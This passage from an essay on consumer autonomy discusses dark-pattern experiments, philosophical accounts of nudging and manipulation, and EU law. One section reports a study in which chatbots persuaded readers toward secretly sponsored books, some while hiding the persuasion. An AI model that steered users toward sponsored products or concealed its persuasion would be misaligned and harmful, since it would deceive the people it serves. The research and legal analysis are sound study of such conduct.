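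Consumers who notice an influence may still fail to resist it. In the disclosure experiments, defaults kept much of their effect after a warning, and the gym member could describe the manager's technique perfectly and still give in to it.

### Websites that make refusal hard

Many websites let customers refuse an offer but make the refusal hard to find or complete. Critics call these designs dark patterns. *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2021) tested them on representative samples of American adults. In the first experiment, people answered a survey about privacy and then read that the company had enrolled them in an identity theft protection plan. The plan was free at first but would later cost $8.99 a month for some people and $38.99 for others. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*, participants believed their own money was at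 stake. The researchers charged no one and explained this at the end.

The researchers varied how people could refuse:

| Version | What a person had to do to refuse | Share who signed up |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Click "Decline" | 11.3% |
| Mild | Choose "Other options" instead of a recommended "Accept", state that they did not want to protect their data, and give a reason | 25.8% |
| Aggressive | Go through similar steps, wait through timed screens about identity theft, and answer a confusing final question | 41.9% |

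The final question was whether people were sure they wanted to decline, and the possible answers were "Yes" and "No, cancel". Someone trying to cancel the plan could easily click "No, cancel" and keep it.

The plain version shows that about 88.7 people in 100 would refuse if refusing were simple. If the groups were otherwise alike, we can work out how many of these would-be refusers each design enrolled:

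mild: (25.8 − 11.3) / 88.7 ≈ 0.16

aggressive: (41.9 − 11.3) / 88.7 ≈ 0.34

The mild design enrolled about one in six of the people who would otherwise have refused the plan, and the aggressive design enrolled about one in three. These are minimum figures, since a design may also have annoyed some people into refusing a plan they would otherwise have taken. But the percentages leave out people who abandoned the survey, and on a real website leaving would amount to refusing. The figure for the aggressive design may therefore be somewhat too high.

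The would-be refusers probably signed up for different reasons. Some may have decided that refusing wasn't worth another minute, and a few may have learned from the screens that they wanted the plan after all. Others may have misread the final question. Those people did resist, but the design led them to buy the plan while they were trying to refuse it.

Less educated people were significantly more susceptible to the mild design, so a design can be harder for some customers to resist than for others. The aggressive design provoked a strong backlash and the mild one didn't, so a seller who wants repeat customers has a reason to prefer the mild one. When the design obstructed refusal, the price made no difference to how many people signed up, which suggests that many of them weren't weighing the offer.

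Luguri and Strahilevitz compared individual techniques in a second experiment, and participants were again indifferent to price. Hidden information, trick questions and obstruction worked best. Loaded language and claims about what other customers were doing worked moderately well, while messages telling people to act immediately had no effect.

Newer evidence from ordinary browsing also suggests that obstruction strongly affects people's choices. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) had people install a browser extension that randomly changed the cookie notices they saw. Hiding the consent options behind one extra click had the largest effect, and purely visual changes had smaller effects. But people accepted all cookies more than half of the time even without any such design, so a high acceptance rate doesn't by itself show that refusing was difficult.

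Even people who are trying to refuse can fail. In later experiments, a team that included Strahilevitz, Matthew Kugler and the computer scientist Marshini Chetty asked participants to protect their privacy as fully as possible on a video-streaming site. Obstructive and confusing settings still led many of them to give up information. *Designed to Deceive*, a University of Chicago article about this research, concludes that knowledge isn't enough to beat dark patterns.

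### An open option that few people take

A company can truthfully say that customers are free to cancel and that each step of cancelling is easy, even though most of those who try fail. Suppose that at every step, one in ten of the people still trying gives up or clicks the wrong button. After *n* steps, the share who have succeeded is

0.9ⁿ,

which is 66 per cent after four steps, 35 per cent after ten and 12 per cent after twenty. Whether customers can resist therefore depends on the whole route out, and a seller can't establish it by defending one screen at a time.

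The test should also count only people who want to refuse. Hardly anyone in a restaurant sends back the free bread, but that's because they like bread, not because they can't resist the restaurant's influence. The plain version in the identity-theft experiment was useful because it showed how many people refuse when nothing makes refusing harder.

### When the influence is open, resistible and welcome

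Suppose a sales technique passes all these tests: the seller announces it, anyone can refuse it in a second, and the customer is glad of it. Enoch (2023) argues in *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy* that the customer's choice still falls short of full autonomy.

Enoch's argument begins by distinguishing sovereignty, which is having the final say over what one does, from non-alienation, which is living by one's deep commitments. A person can have one without the other. When Enoch breaks his diet to eat a fancy dessert, he is sovereign because nobody has forced him, but he has acted against a commitment he cares about. If his son takes the dessert away over his protests, Enoch keeps to the commitment but loses the final say.

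In Enoch's main example, he keeps kosher, but bacon sometimes tempts him. A cafeteria owner who knows that people tend to choose food at eye level puts the bacon somewhere else to help him. He could still take it at no extra cost, and by leaving it he lives by his commitments. The owner has therefore preserved both his freedom to choose and his ability to live by his commitments, yet Enoch thinks something is missing.

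Enoch asks why a customer who keeps kosher didn't take the bacon. If it was at eye level and the customer resisted it, a good answer is that it was his choice and he keeps kosher. If the owner had moved it away from eye level, a good answer also has to mention where the owner put it. The customer has the final say and lives by his commitments in both cases, but only in the first does he live by them *because* he had the final say. Enoch argues that full autonomy requires this connection and that nudging breaks it.

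He compares this with a belief that is true but doesn't amount to knowledge. In a standard example, a woman looks at a station clock, sees that it says ten past four and believes it. She is right, and she has good grounds, since the clock has always been reliable. But it stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Most philosophers deny that she knows the time, because she is right by luck and not because of her good grounds. Some explain this by treating knowledge as an achievement, like an archer's. An archer who shoots skilfully may still hit the bullseye by a fluke, and then the hit isn't fully her achievement. Enoch thinks that autonomy has the same structure:

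| | Success | Ability or control | Full achievement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archer | Hits the bullseye | Shoots skilfully | Hits it because she shot skilfully |
| Believer | Has a true belief | Forms beliefs well | Has a true belief because she formed it well |
| Diner | Lives by his commitments | Has the final say | Lives by them because he had the final say |

Enoch concludes that nudging upsets autonomy "always and as a matter of necessity", though often only slightly. The more the nudge explains the choice, the greater the loss. If almost everyone stays with a default pension, the default explains nearly all of a new employee's saving, whereas with a weak default more of the explanation lies with her. He extends the conclusion to a cafeteria that announces its nudges on a sign at the entrance, and even to people who nudge themselves, such as an academic who leaves his chocolate in the department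 office so that he won't eat it at his desk. The academic would have achieved more by keeping it on his desk and eating it in moderation.

The woman who likes to allow herself a treat is a commercial example. She can easily leave the chocolate at the till, she knows why it is there, and buying it fits how she wants to live. If the display still explains why she bought it, Enoch's argument implies that her choice was a little less autonomous than if the treat had been her own idea. His argument supports step 3 of the argument for "always" better than the idea of bypassing reason does, because it doesn't require showing that she made a mistake, resented the display or had trouble refusing.

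### Does the nudge always explain the choice?

When Enoch says "always", he means only effective nudges. A display at the till doesn't explain the purchases of customers who would have bought chocolate anyway. He replies that it may be impossible to tell which customers the nudge affected, so no customer can know that she decided without it. But a customer who would have bought the chocolate wherever it was displayed has lost no control over her purchase, even if nobody can prove it.

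Whether an explanation is good also depends on what people take for granted. When someone asks why a house burned down, we mention the match and not the oxygen, because we expect oxygen to be there. Enoch accepts this and allows an exception for settings where everyone assumes a lot of nudging. Supermarkets seem to be such settings. If so, "she fancied some chocolate" may be a good explanation of a purchase at the till. Enoch suggests limiting the relevant settings to those that matter to the person and her autonomy, but isn't sure exactly how.

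Customers with no relevant commitments pose another difficulty. Enoch discusses a customer who is nudged towards one brand of chocolate and doesn't much care which brand she gets. Her commitments can't explain her choice with or without the nudge, so the nudge has no connection to break. He answers that the nudge would have broken the connection if she had cared. That seems doubtful, because the nudge may work on her only because she doesn't care. If she had strongly preferred the other brand, she would probably have reached past the brand at eye level, and her preference would have explained her choice.

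Enoch also has to distinguish nudging from giving information. If a waiter tells Enoch that a dish contains bacon and he avoids it, a full explanation of his choice will mention what the waiter said, yet the waiter hasn't reduced his autonomy. Enoch replies that information enters a person's reasoning, whereas nudges arguably bypass it. But the idea of bypassing reason is disputed, and elsewhere he says that a nudge can break the connection even if the person is reasoning extremely well. The careful travel agency's ticked box is a hard case for him. It is a default, but a customer who keeps the insurance because the agency "probably knows" is relying on good evidence, much as Enoch relies on the waiter. It is hard to see why the ticked box must reduce the customer's autonomy if the waiter's remark doesn't reduce Enoch's.

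### Self-guidance

Parmer divides nudging into three parts: a feature of the shop makes it possible to use a rule of thumb, the customer starts to follow the rule, and she then acts on it unless she sees a reason to do something else. For Parmer, people guide themselves when they act from their own point of view on their reasons, which requires them to reason well. A customer who takes the first snack that is good enough has judged it by her own standards, so she can guide herself while responding to a nudge.

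This suggests a different answer to Enoch's question of why she took those crisps. She took them because they were good enough and she didn't want to spend longer looking. We can give that answer by citing her own judgement, without mentioning the layout. But to explain why she took those crisps instead of the better ones by the till, we have to mention the layout. Both questions are reasonable, and we can't tell from the case which one determines how autonomous she was.

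Parmer still thinks that the grocer exerts substantial control over customers and probably undermines some aspect of their autonomy other than self-guidance. In the original example, the grocer puts high-profit snacks by the entrance and better snacks, at about the same price, by the tills. Customers take the ones by the entrance because they see no reason to keep looking. The layout works better the more content they are, since contented customers don't want to interrupt what they are doing.

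That is a serious problem for tests based on resistance, because these customers could easily walk past the first shelf, but the grocer correctly expects that they won't want to. It is less clear that they lose autonomy. If they would be annoyed to learn about the better snacks, the layout has kept them from something they cared about. If they wouldn't mind, the grocer has predicted their choice, as a friend might predict which pub they will suggest.

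### Setting goals and reaching them

Engelen and Nys think it is too demanding to require that people do what they want *because* they want it, a requirement close to Enoch's. A woman may have a good reason to get up, such as a job interview, but actually get out of bed because she wants to stop her alarm clock. They don't think the alarm makes her less autonomous.

On one account, autonomy is the ability to set one's own ends, and "autocracy" is the ability to achieve them. A vegetarian with a weakness for meat has set her own end but sometimes fails to achieve it. A canteen that makes the vegetarian dish more prominent may help her avoid meat without changing what she values. The nudge would then leave her autonomy intact and increase her autocracy.

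Many people have no settled preference about what to have for lunch, but they do have broader values. Engelen and Nys say these values set the "perimeters of autonomy", within which a person can autonomously choose many different things. Someone who opposes cruelty to animals can buy lentils or mushrooms, and a supermarket that steers her from one to the other keeps her within her perimeters. They think nudges seldom push people outside their perimeters, since a nudge is unlikely to make a vegetarian buy lamb chops.

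This account works well for lentils and mushrooms, but less well for temptations. The dieter at the till has set his own goal, and the shop makes it harder to achieve. Engelen and Nys would say that the shop impairs his autocracy, not his autonomy. But if autonomy means governing one's choices by one's own values, as it does here, failing to act on those values is also a loss of autonomy. Their account is therefore better at explaining why steering can be harmless than at showing that it usually is. They also concede that supermarkets exploit the room within people's perimeters for profit, though they don't think the objection to this is mainly about autonomy.

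### Saving attention for other things

A person who carefully weighed every purchase would have less time and attention for other things. At one minute per item, she would spend almost an hour deliberating over a weekly shop of fifty items, and she might then have less patience for comparing mortgages in the evening. Engelen and Nys report Sunstein's argument that having to make choices about everything would reduce people's autonomy, because they couldn't concentrate on what they thought most worth their attention.

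One defense of steering consumers' choices is that it frees their attention for other choices. Critics object that this justifies steering only minor decisions, while many nudges concern pensions, insurance and organ donation. Even a minor choice, such as what to have for lunch, may matter a great deal if someone makes it the same way for ten years. Critics also note that freeing attention helps autonomy only indirectly and doesn't show that the steered choice is itself autonomous.

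Still, a shopper can decide to let product placement determine her minor purchases, like the man who buys the same cereal every week to save his attention. If she decides always to take whichever tinned tomatoes are at eye level, that policy is hers and helps explain each tin she buys. In a draft paper on forming beliefs, Enoch himself says that letting someone else make a decision, for instance about a pension, can be a way of exercising autonomy. He has in mind people who care only about getting the decision right and recognize that someone else is more likely to do so. The tomato buyer wants to save attention, and she leaves the decision to a shop that isn't trying to find her the best tomatoes. But if she knows this and doesn't mind, it is difficult to say what she has lost. This defence doesn't cover a shopper who never adopted such a policy and would be surprised to learn how she chooses.

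### Less than ideal or less than before

Enoch compares a nudged choice with an ideal in which the person manages without help. Whether the nudge diminished her autonomy is a different question, because to answer it we need to know how self-governed her choice would otherwise have been. In his bacon example, there are three possible outcomes:

1. He sees the bacon and resists it unaided.
2. He leaves the bacon because the owner has put it out of the way.
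3. He sees the bacon and gives in.

The second outcome falls short of the first. But if the man would otherwise have given in, the owner has moved him from the third outcome to the second. He has the final say in both, but in the second he also lives by his commitments, so the nudge has probably made his choice more self-governed. Enoch grants that a nudge can be good for a person's autonomy overall and still fall short of the ideal. If the man would have resisted unaided, the owner has deprived him of a small achievement, and it makes more sense to say that the nudge diminished his autonomy.

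The argument therefore shows at most that an effective nudge always leaves a choice less than ideally autonomous, not that non-reflective influence always diminishes autonomy. The cases of the indifferent customer and the honest default cast doubt even on the weaker claim.

Enoch doesn't claim that influencing consumers' non-reflective choices always violates their autonomy, and his argument doesn't support that claim. He holds that a nudge is wrong on grounds of autonomy only if the nudger owed the other person something better. Suppose a man knows that his partner gives way more easily after a good meal, so he waits until after dinner to suggest where to go on holiday. Enoch thinks partners usually owe it to each other not to bypass each other's reasoning entirely, but may smile when they raise the subject. He doesn't say what shops owe their customers, so anyone who uses his argument to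 accuse a shop of violating autonomy has to show separately that the shop had such a duty.

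## Allowing for the seller's aims and the number of influences

Enoch's argument leaves open what a shop owes its customers, which may depend on the shop's aims. A health ministry and a supermarket can both put fruit at eye level, but for different reasons. Ivanković and Engelen argue that anyone who thinks the ministry's nudge threatens autonomy should worry more about the supermarket's. Both nudges work through the same automatic shortcuts, so if one reduces people's control over their choices, the other does too. Sellers also lack constraints that bind governments, and they nudge people far more often.

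This is only a comparison, so it doesn't imply that sellers' nudges always diminish autonomy. Ivanković and Engelen accept that a customer who doesn't care which of ten nearly identical toilet papers she buys loses nothing when a shop steers her towards one of them.

### Constraints that sellers lack

A government that nudges people is supposed to keep the nudge mild, so that it is easy and inexpensive to avoid, to serve people's interests as they themselves see them, and to be able to justify the nudge in public. It gives up little by keeping its nudges mild, because it can fall back on laws and taxes if they fail. A seller can't compel anyone to buy, so it has a reason to make its nudges strong and to keep quiet about them. It may serve its customers' interests, but only when that is profitable.

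Some companies sell the nudge itself. People buy activity trackers because the reminders get them to exercise, and Ivanković and Engelen see nothing wrong with this, since the customers know what they are getting and want it. They contrast selling a nudge with nudging to sell, where the seller uses customers' mental shortcuts to make a purchase more likely. One product can do both, as when a tracker reminds its owner to walk and then offers her a premium subscription on the evening she feels worst about not having walked. She agreed to the reminders but not to the timing of the offer.

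Nudges to sell also differ in whom they are meant to benefit. A Pareto nudge is meant to raise the seller's profit and serve the customer's interests, while an exploitative nudge is meant to raise profit at the customer's expense. Ivanković and Engelen classify nudges by the seller's intention, so an exploitative nudge that fails to earn the seller anything is still exploitative. This leaves some ordinary cases unclassified. For example, supermarkets put fruit near the entrance because it spoils quickly. If customers then eat more fruit and are glad of it, both sides gain, but the shop intended only to sell the fruit before it spoiled.

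### Do governments behave any better?

Governments have interests of their own. The economist James Buchanan argued that people are as self-interested in politics as in markets, and a minister might choose a nudge because it is cheaper than a subsidy and less unpopular than a tax. Ivanković and Engelen reply that they are comparing institutions rather than motives. Elections, a free press and codes of conduct for officials give a democratic government reasons to behave well even if its ministers are selfish. Critics can also accuse a government of breaking its own principles if it nudges people covertly for its own benefit, whereas people don't expect a sweet manufacturer to have committed to such restraint.

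This reply depends on how well the institutions work, which varies from country to country. Sellers also face some competitive pressure that governments don't, since customers who dislike one supermarket can switch to another but can't switch tax offices.

Mark White, whose *The Manipulation of Choice* Ivanković and Engelen discuss, thinks that government nudges are more disrespectful than those of businesses. In his view, officials presume to know what is good for people, while everybody knows that businesses pursue profit, so customers can be on their guard. Ivanković and Engelen answer that it can also be disrespectful not to care what customers value. Businesses also aren't always open about their motives, since many spend heavily on persuading customers that they care. And a shopper can know that shops use tricks without knowing which trick a particular shop is using on her.

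### Does competition punish exploitation?

The economist Robert Sugden regards markets as a way for people to benefit each other. A business that gives its customers a bad deal should lose them to one that doesn't, and Arrington similarly expected people not to buy a disappointing product twice. If so, competition would favour Pareto nudges even without rules.

Customers can punish a seller only if they notice that they got a bad deal and blame the seller for it. They can probably do this with yoghurt, which they buy every week and can judge by tasting. But Ivanković and Engelen point out that people forget purchases, overestimate their own immunity to advertising and invent good reasons for what they have already bought. People also buy some things, such as a house or a funeral, too rarely to learn much from the experience.

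In some markets competition even rewards exploitation. Suppose one phone company charges a flat £20 a month. Its rival charges £15 plus fees, which customers expect to average £2 but which actually average £10. The rival's plan seems to cost £17 but costs £25 on average, so the honest company loses customers despite being £5 cheaper. Sunstein thinks this happens with phone plans, credit cards and mortgages, where a company offering a clear and simple product may do badly because it isn't profiting from people's mistakes. Sugden himself, in work with Alexia Gaudeul, described how firms can use needlessly complicated prices to exploit customers' limited ability to compare them.

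### More influences than anyone can resist

Every seller also has a reason to nudge because its competitors do. Ivanković and Engelen call the resulting accumulation of influences "stacking". A person may easily resist any one of them but not all of them together. *Consumer Autonomy or Illusion?* (Nokhiz and Ruwanpathirana, 2025) lists several that occur on a phone alone: personalized recommendations, countdown timers, low-stock alerts, offers to pay later and reward points.

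An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a shopper meets 200 deliberate influences during a forty-minute trip, and she needs ten seconds to notice one and set it aside. Dealing with all of them would take

200 × 10 = 2,000 seconds,

or about 33 minutes, which leaves her less than seven minutes to shop. If she can spare only five minutes, she can deal with 30 influences and will leave the other 170 unexamined. If one in fifty of those changes what she buys, she will go home with three or four purchases that she would not otherwise have made. She could have resisted the influence behind any one of them.

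Ivanković and Engelen admit that the real effect of stacking is unknown. Some influences may cancel each other out, and people may learn to ignore most of them, as they ignore traffic noise. The calculation also assumes that she has to deal with the influences one at a time. A shopping list lets her ignore most of the 200 without noticing them, and an advertisement blocker does the same online. But she has to think of using these defences and then keep using them, which is harder for some people than for others. Ivanković and Engelen cite research by Sendhil Mullainathan and Eldar Shafir suggesting that shortages of money and time take up attention and weaken self-control. If that is right, stacking may affect poor people's autonomy most.

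Stacking might also affect what people value. A single billboard is unlikely to change anyone's idea of a good life, but Ivanković and Engelen think a long series of nudges in the same direction conceivably could, because each small purchase gives a person another reason to see herself as someone who buys such things. They have no evidence of how often this happens.

### Who is responsible for a stack?

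If one business controls most of the influences, it is responsible for their combined effect. Casinos are the clearest case. Ivanković and Engelen cite Natasha Schüll's study of how casinos combine architecture, colour and sound to keep people gambling. A casino can't excuse the combined effect by pointing out that anyone could resist a single influence, such as the carpet.

On a high street or a phone, the 200 influences may come from 150 firms that have had no contact with each other. If one firm removes its display, the shopper needs 1,990 seconds instead of 2,000, and she still can't cope. Each firm can truthfully say that its own display makes almost no difference. Each driver in a traffic jam can say the same about their own car, but together the drivers still cause the jam. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Introduction and overview of chapters*, summarize a related point by Massimiliano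 Cappuccio, Constantine Sandis and Austin Wyatt about online platforms that try to keep people engaged. On this account, the resulting manipulation resembles collective action and doesn't trace back to any individual's intentions.

It would be harsh to accuse each firm of violating the shopper's autonomy by adding its ten seconds. Ivanković and Engelen agree that expecting one firm to hold back is too demanding if its rivals would then put it out of business. A limit that applies to everyone avoids this problem. In 2006 São Paulo banned advertising from its public spaces, including billboards, buses and taxis, so complying put no advertiser at a disadvantage to its rivals. A government that instead answers sellers' nudges with its own increases the number of influences on shoppers.

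Stacking can therefore diminish a person's autonomy without anyone violating it. The shopper may control her spending less well because of the combined influence of 150 firms, even though no single firm has done enough to wrong her.

### Influence that nobody can avoid

Some product has to be at eye level, so shops can't avoid all influence on their customers. But this doesn't excuse every deliberate influence, as the case of the man who bumps his rival off the underground train shows. His case doesn't show that deliberate influence is always wrong, though, because he meant to harm someone, and a grocer who puts his own tomatoes at eye level may harm nobody.

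Deliberate influences also differ from accidental ones in that sellers can make them all push in the same direction. Suppose a hundred equally strong cues surround a shopper, and each is as likely to encourage saving as spending. The cues mostly cancel out, leaving a typical net push of about √100 = 10 cues either way. If sellers arrange all hundred to encourage spending, the net push is 100. So sellers could reduce the combined pressure on shoppers even if they couldn't reduce the number of influences.

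A broader version of the objection is that markets can't exist without nudging, since every seller must present its goods somehow. Ivanković and Engelen reply that this is true only of some practices. A market needs shelves and price lists, but not fees that customers can't find. Sunstein adds that doctors, friends and lovers also appeal to people's automatic responses, and that it would be extreme to condemn them all. That is a good reason not to condemn a technique merely for being non-reflective, but it doesn't excuse uses that work against what the customer values, however common they are.

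### Does the seller's motive affect the buyer's autonomy?

Suppose three newsagents have chocolate beside the till. In the first, a new assistant put it there without thinking. In the second, the owner put it there to sell more. The third is in a hospital, and a nurse put it there because diabetic visitors sometimes need sugar quickly. A dieter who gives in at any of them has the same experience and the same chance to refuse. If the motive for placing the chocolate there affected how far he governed his choice, he couldn't know how autonomous he had been without finding out why it was there.

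The seller's motive therefore seems to belong in a test of whether the seller wronged the customer, not in a test of whether the customer lost autonomy. Motive can still be evidence about autonomy, because an owner who wants sales will try something else when customers learn to ignore a display, whereas an accidental display stays as it is. Motive also matters indirectly on Christman's account, because a customer may refuse to accept an influence once he knows its purpose.

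There may also be something wrong with manipulation even when it doesn't reduce autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to return. A friend manipulates her into keeping to her decision, which arguably supports her autonomy. Yet it seems the friend would have done better to help her without manipulation.

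One candidate is indifference to the other person's reasons. In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk proposes that someone acts manipulatively if he tries to get another person to do, think or feel something, and disregards whether his method reveals any reasons she has for doing so. A manipulative salesman uses flattery because it sells cars, and would use it whether or not it helped the buyer see why she should want one. Klenk originally called such influence "careless", but prefers "indifferent" in *Rethinking Manipulation*, because "careless" suggested laziness and many manipulators plan with great care.

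This account handles open influence better than the theory that manipulation must be hidden. In one of Klenk's examples, Zaire works in online marketing and has no plans to have children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly why and tries to ignore them, but she begins to doubt her decision. Klenk also objects that if manipulation had to be hidden, a buyer could stop a salesman's conduct from being manipulative just by seeing through it.

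For the same reason, Klenk's definition can't serve as a test of the buyer's autonomy. A buyer who sees through the flattery and walks out has lost no control, even though the salesman has acted manipulatively. Klenk says that the account covers manipulative action and doesn't explain what it is to be manipulated. Under this definition, much selling is also manipulative, since few sellers choose their methods in order to reveal reasons. Klenk accepts this but denies that all manipulation is wrong, giving the example of parents with small children. So anyone who uses the definition to accuse a shop still has to explain why the shop's indifference is objectionable.

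According to Jongepier and Klenk's summary of *Commercial Online Choice Architecture* (2022), Nys and Engelen think that websites' intentions matter, and that there is cause for concern even when a site's aims happen to match its users', because the site typically doesn't care what its users want. Klenk describes a different kind of indifference. A canteen manager who hides the crisps to help his customers keep to their diets cares about their aims, but not about whether his method shows them a reason. A website that is indifferent to its users' aims will help them only while doing so is profitable, which gives them a reason to distrust it but doesn't show that it has made any particular choice less their own.

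### What sellers owe their customers

A theory of what sellers owe consumers would help to identify when sellers violate consumers' autonomy. Anker (2020), in *Autonomy as license to operate*, argues that marketing is legitimate only because consumers can freely accept or decline what it offers. To do so freely, a consumer must respond to reasons and bring her immediate desires into line with her higher-order ones. The market must also give her easy access to information that is relevant, sufficient, understandable and short enough to read in a reasonable time.

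Anker adds that sellers must not deliberately exploit known weaknesses in people's decision-making, even by telling the truth. For example, many people take "organic" to mean healthy, so the word can mislead them when it appears on a chocolate bar. Sports drinks are a similar case. Laboratory tests show that they improve performance, but only in intense exercise lasting more than 90 minutes, which few people who see the advertisements ever do. Anker judges information by whether the average consumer in the seller's target group would understand it. A seller of payday loans therefore can't defend an obscure contract by saying that an accountant could follow it.

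These conditions work well for misleading claims but less well for non-reflective influence. A shopper standing beside the chocolate has all the relevant information. Anker's definition also requires her decision to result from critical reflection on that information, and nearly every habitual purchase fails that standard. The rule against exploiting known weaknesses is more useful, and one could extend it from what sellers say to how they arrange their shops and websites. Even then, the number of influences would remain a problem. If fifty companies each provided a notice that took a reasonable two minutes to read, reading them all would take an hour and forty minutes.

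### Influence fitted to one person

A shop can't tell the dieter at the till from the woman who enjoys a treat, but a company that tracks individuals may be able to. It can show the dieter an offer at the hour when he usually gives in and change the offer if he starts to ignore it, so his resistance helps the company find one that works better. It also can't claim not to know which customers it is leading into mistakes. Anker's standard becomes stricter too, because the average member of the targeted group is now the one person being targeted.

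Targeting can also help people, for instance by offering travel insurance only to those likely to need it. It is dangerous when it fits an influence to someone's weaknesses instead of her needs. A company may do this without anyone there intending it, if its software selects the messages that sell and nobody asks why they work. Klenk's account covers such cases better than one based on harmful intentions, because the company still chose a method without regard to whether it reveals reasons.

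Chatbots can adapt to a customer within a single conversation. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested their commercial influence on 2,012 Americans who read e-books. Each person chose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500, using either an ordinary search page or one of five leading chatbots. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone who ignored all promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time. Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Their detection score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they had noticed no bias.

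| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

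Listing the sponsored books first made little difference, but persuasion made a large one. If the groups were otherwise alike, the openly persuasive chatbot won over at least

(61.2 − 26.8) / (100 − 26.8) ≈ 0.47,

or nearly half, of the people who would have chosen an unsponsored book from the neutral chatbot. The warning and labels lowered the share choosing sponsored books by 5.7 points, which may be due to chance.

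The experiment also came close to applying Christman's test. Participants could keep their book or take a dollar instead, and they chose again after learning which books were sponsored and what the experiment was about. At first, between 30 and 39 per cent kept the book, with no clear difference between the groups. After the explanation, that share fell by about 5 points in the groups that had used a persuasive chatbot, compared with 1.2 points in the search group. On balance, roughly one in seven of those who had kept a book after persuasion changed their minds. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had produced genuine conviction. That is doubtful, because most people in every group preferred a dollar to a book, although the books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average. Many probably didn't care much which book they had picked, and people with weak preferences are easy to sway.

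The chatbots mostly influenced participants through words they could assess, so they didn't bypass reason. But they described the sponsored books at length and gave the others flat descriptions or added warnings about them. Participants were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot did more of this, and when it tailored its praise of the sponsored books to what they had said about themselves. However, the researchers didn't vary the tailoring at random, so the experiment can't show how much it affected participants' choices. One session with an inexpensive product also can't show what a chatbot could do after months of learning about a customer.

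The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so a chatbot would have promoted a different book just as warmly if they had picked that one. A reader who described her tastes to get advice was giving the chatbot material for a sales pitch, but her tastes had no effect on which book it promoted.

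## Comparing the tests with legal standards

Lawmakers who want to stop a chatbot from recommending whatever is sponsored must define the offence in words a court can apply, because a judge has to decide the hard cases that a philosopher can leave open. European and American lawmakers have tried several wordings, most of which resemble one of the philosophical tests.

### Material distortion

The broadest European rule is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which covers sales to consumers both in shops and online. Its general clause makes a practice unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and materially distorts, or is likely to materially distort, the economic behaviour of the average consumer. A seller materially distorts behaviour by appreciably impairing the consumer's ability to make an informed decision, and so causing the consumer to make a decision they would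 not otherwise have made.

The clause therefore requires more than a changed choice. *The Economist*'s decoy changed one student's choice by leading her to think about reading on the train, but it left her at least as able to decide as before. A student who took the offer because she mistook it for a bargain has a stronger complaint. The clause works much like the test of subverting reason, with information as its standard of good reasoning.

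The directive's preamble explicitly accepts product placement, brand differentiation and incentives that influence behaviour without impairing informed decisions. The general clause also allows for exaggerated claims not meant literally, such as Revlon's "adventure in paradise". Under European law, then, influence isn't unfair merely because it doesn't take the form of argument.

A separate rule covers aggressive selling, which includes undue influence. A trader exerts undue influence by exploiting a position of power to apply pressure that significantly limits the consumer's ability to make an informed decision. That definition doesn't quite fit the gym manager who phones every evening, because his customer is well informed. The directive still bans his calls, because persistent unwanted phone calls are on its blacklist of practices that are unfair in all circumstances. The list also includes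 false claims that an offer is about to end and telling a customer that the seller's job depends on the sale. A regulator doesn't have to show that any of these practices distorted anyone's decision.

For practices outside the blacklist, much depends on how they affect the average consumer, whom the directive describes as reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. Suppose a website used the mild obstruction that Luguri and Strahilevitz tested, which enrolled about one in six people who would otherwise have refused. The trader could argue that the design didn't distort the average consumer's behaviour, because the other five still refused. But the sixth may have ended up with a plan she never wanted. The directive's average consumer test isn't statistical, so courts must judge how such a consumer would typically react.

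In November 2024 the EU's Court of Justice said that defining the average consumer as careful doesn't exclude the possibility that cognitive biases impair the consumer's decisions. The Italian competition authority had objected to a lender, Compass Banca, offering customers a loan and an unrelated insurance policy at the same time. The court held that offering the two together isn't unfair in all circumstances. A regulator has to show what the framing did in the particular case, much as a philosopher who applies the test of subverting reason has to.

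### Websites and AI systems

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, which the EU adopted in 2022, forbids online platforms to design their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or that otherwise materially distorts or impairs their ability to make "free and informed decisions". Because decisions must be free as well as informed, the article can cover a cancellation page that is accurate but exhausting to use. The act's preamble refers to "autonomous and informed choices" and covers designs that impair them "on purpose or in effect", so a platform can't excuse a design by saying it meant no harm. But the article doesn't define "manipulates", and it doesn't apply to practices that the 2005 directive or EU data protection law already covers, which excludes most selling to consumers.

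The AI Act comes closest to the philosophers' vocabulary. Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", but only if the system has the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision. The distortion must also lead someone to make a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and it must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

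The first of these phrases concerns whether the influence is hidden, but under the others, hidden influence isn't enough for a ban. If an AI system flashed "Lipton Ice" at thirsty viewers and sold them an iced tea, the article probably wouldn't forbid it, because an unwanted drink isn't significant harm. The same goes for the chatbots that talked people into choosing sponsored books. European broadcasting law, by contrast, bans subliminal techniques in advertising outright, without requiring proof of harm or even of an effect. This is one of the strictest bans on any technique discussed here, even though the evidence that subliminal advertising works is some of the weakest.

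In February 2025 the European Commission published non-binding guidelines on the AI Act's prohibitions. In them, the Commission interprets material distortion in line with the 2005 directive and counts financial as well as physical and psychological harm. It also distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is open and leaves people able to decide for themselves. Lawful persuasion may appeal to emotion, so the Commission doesn't treat every non-rational factor as manipulative. Philosophers made a similar move when the idea of bypassing reason proved too broad.

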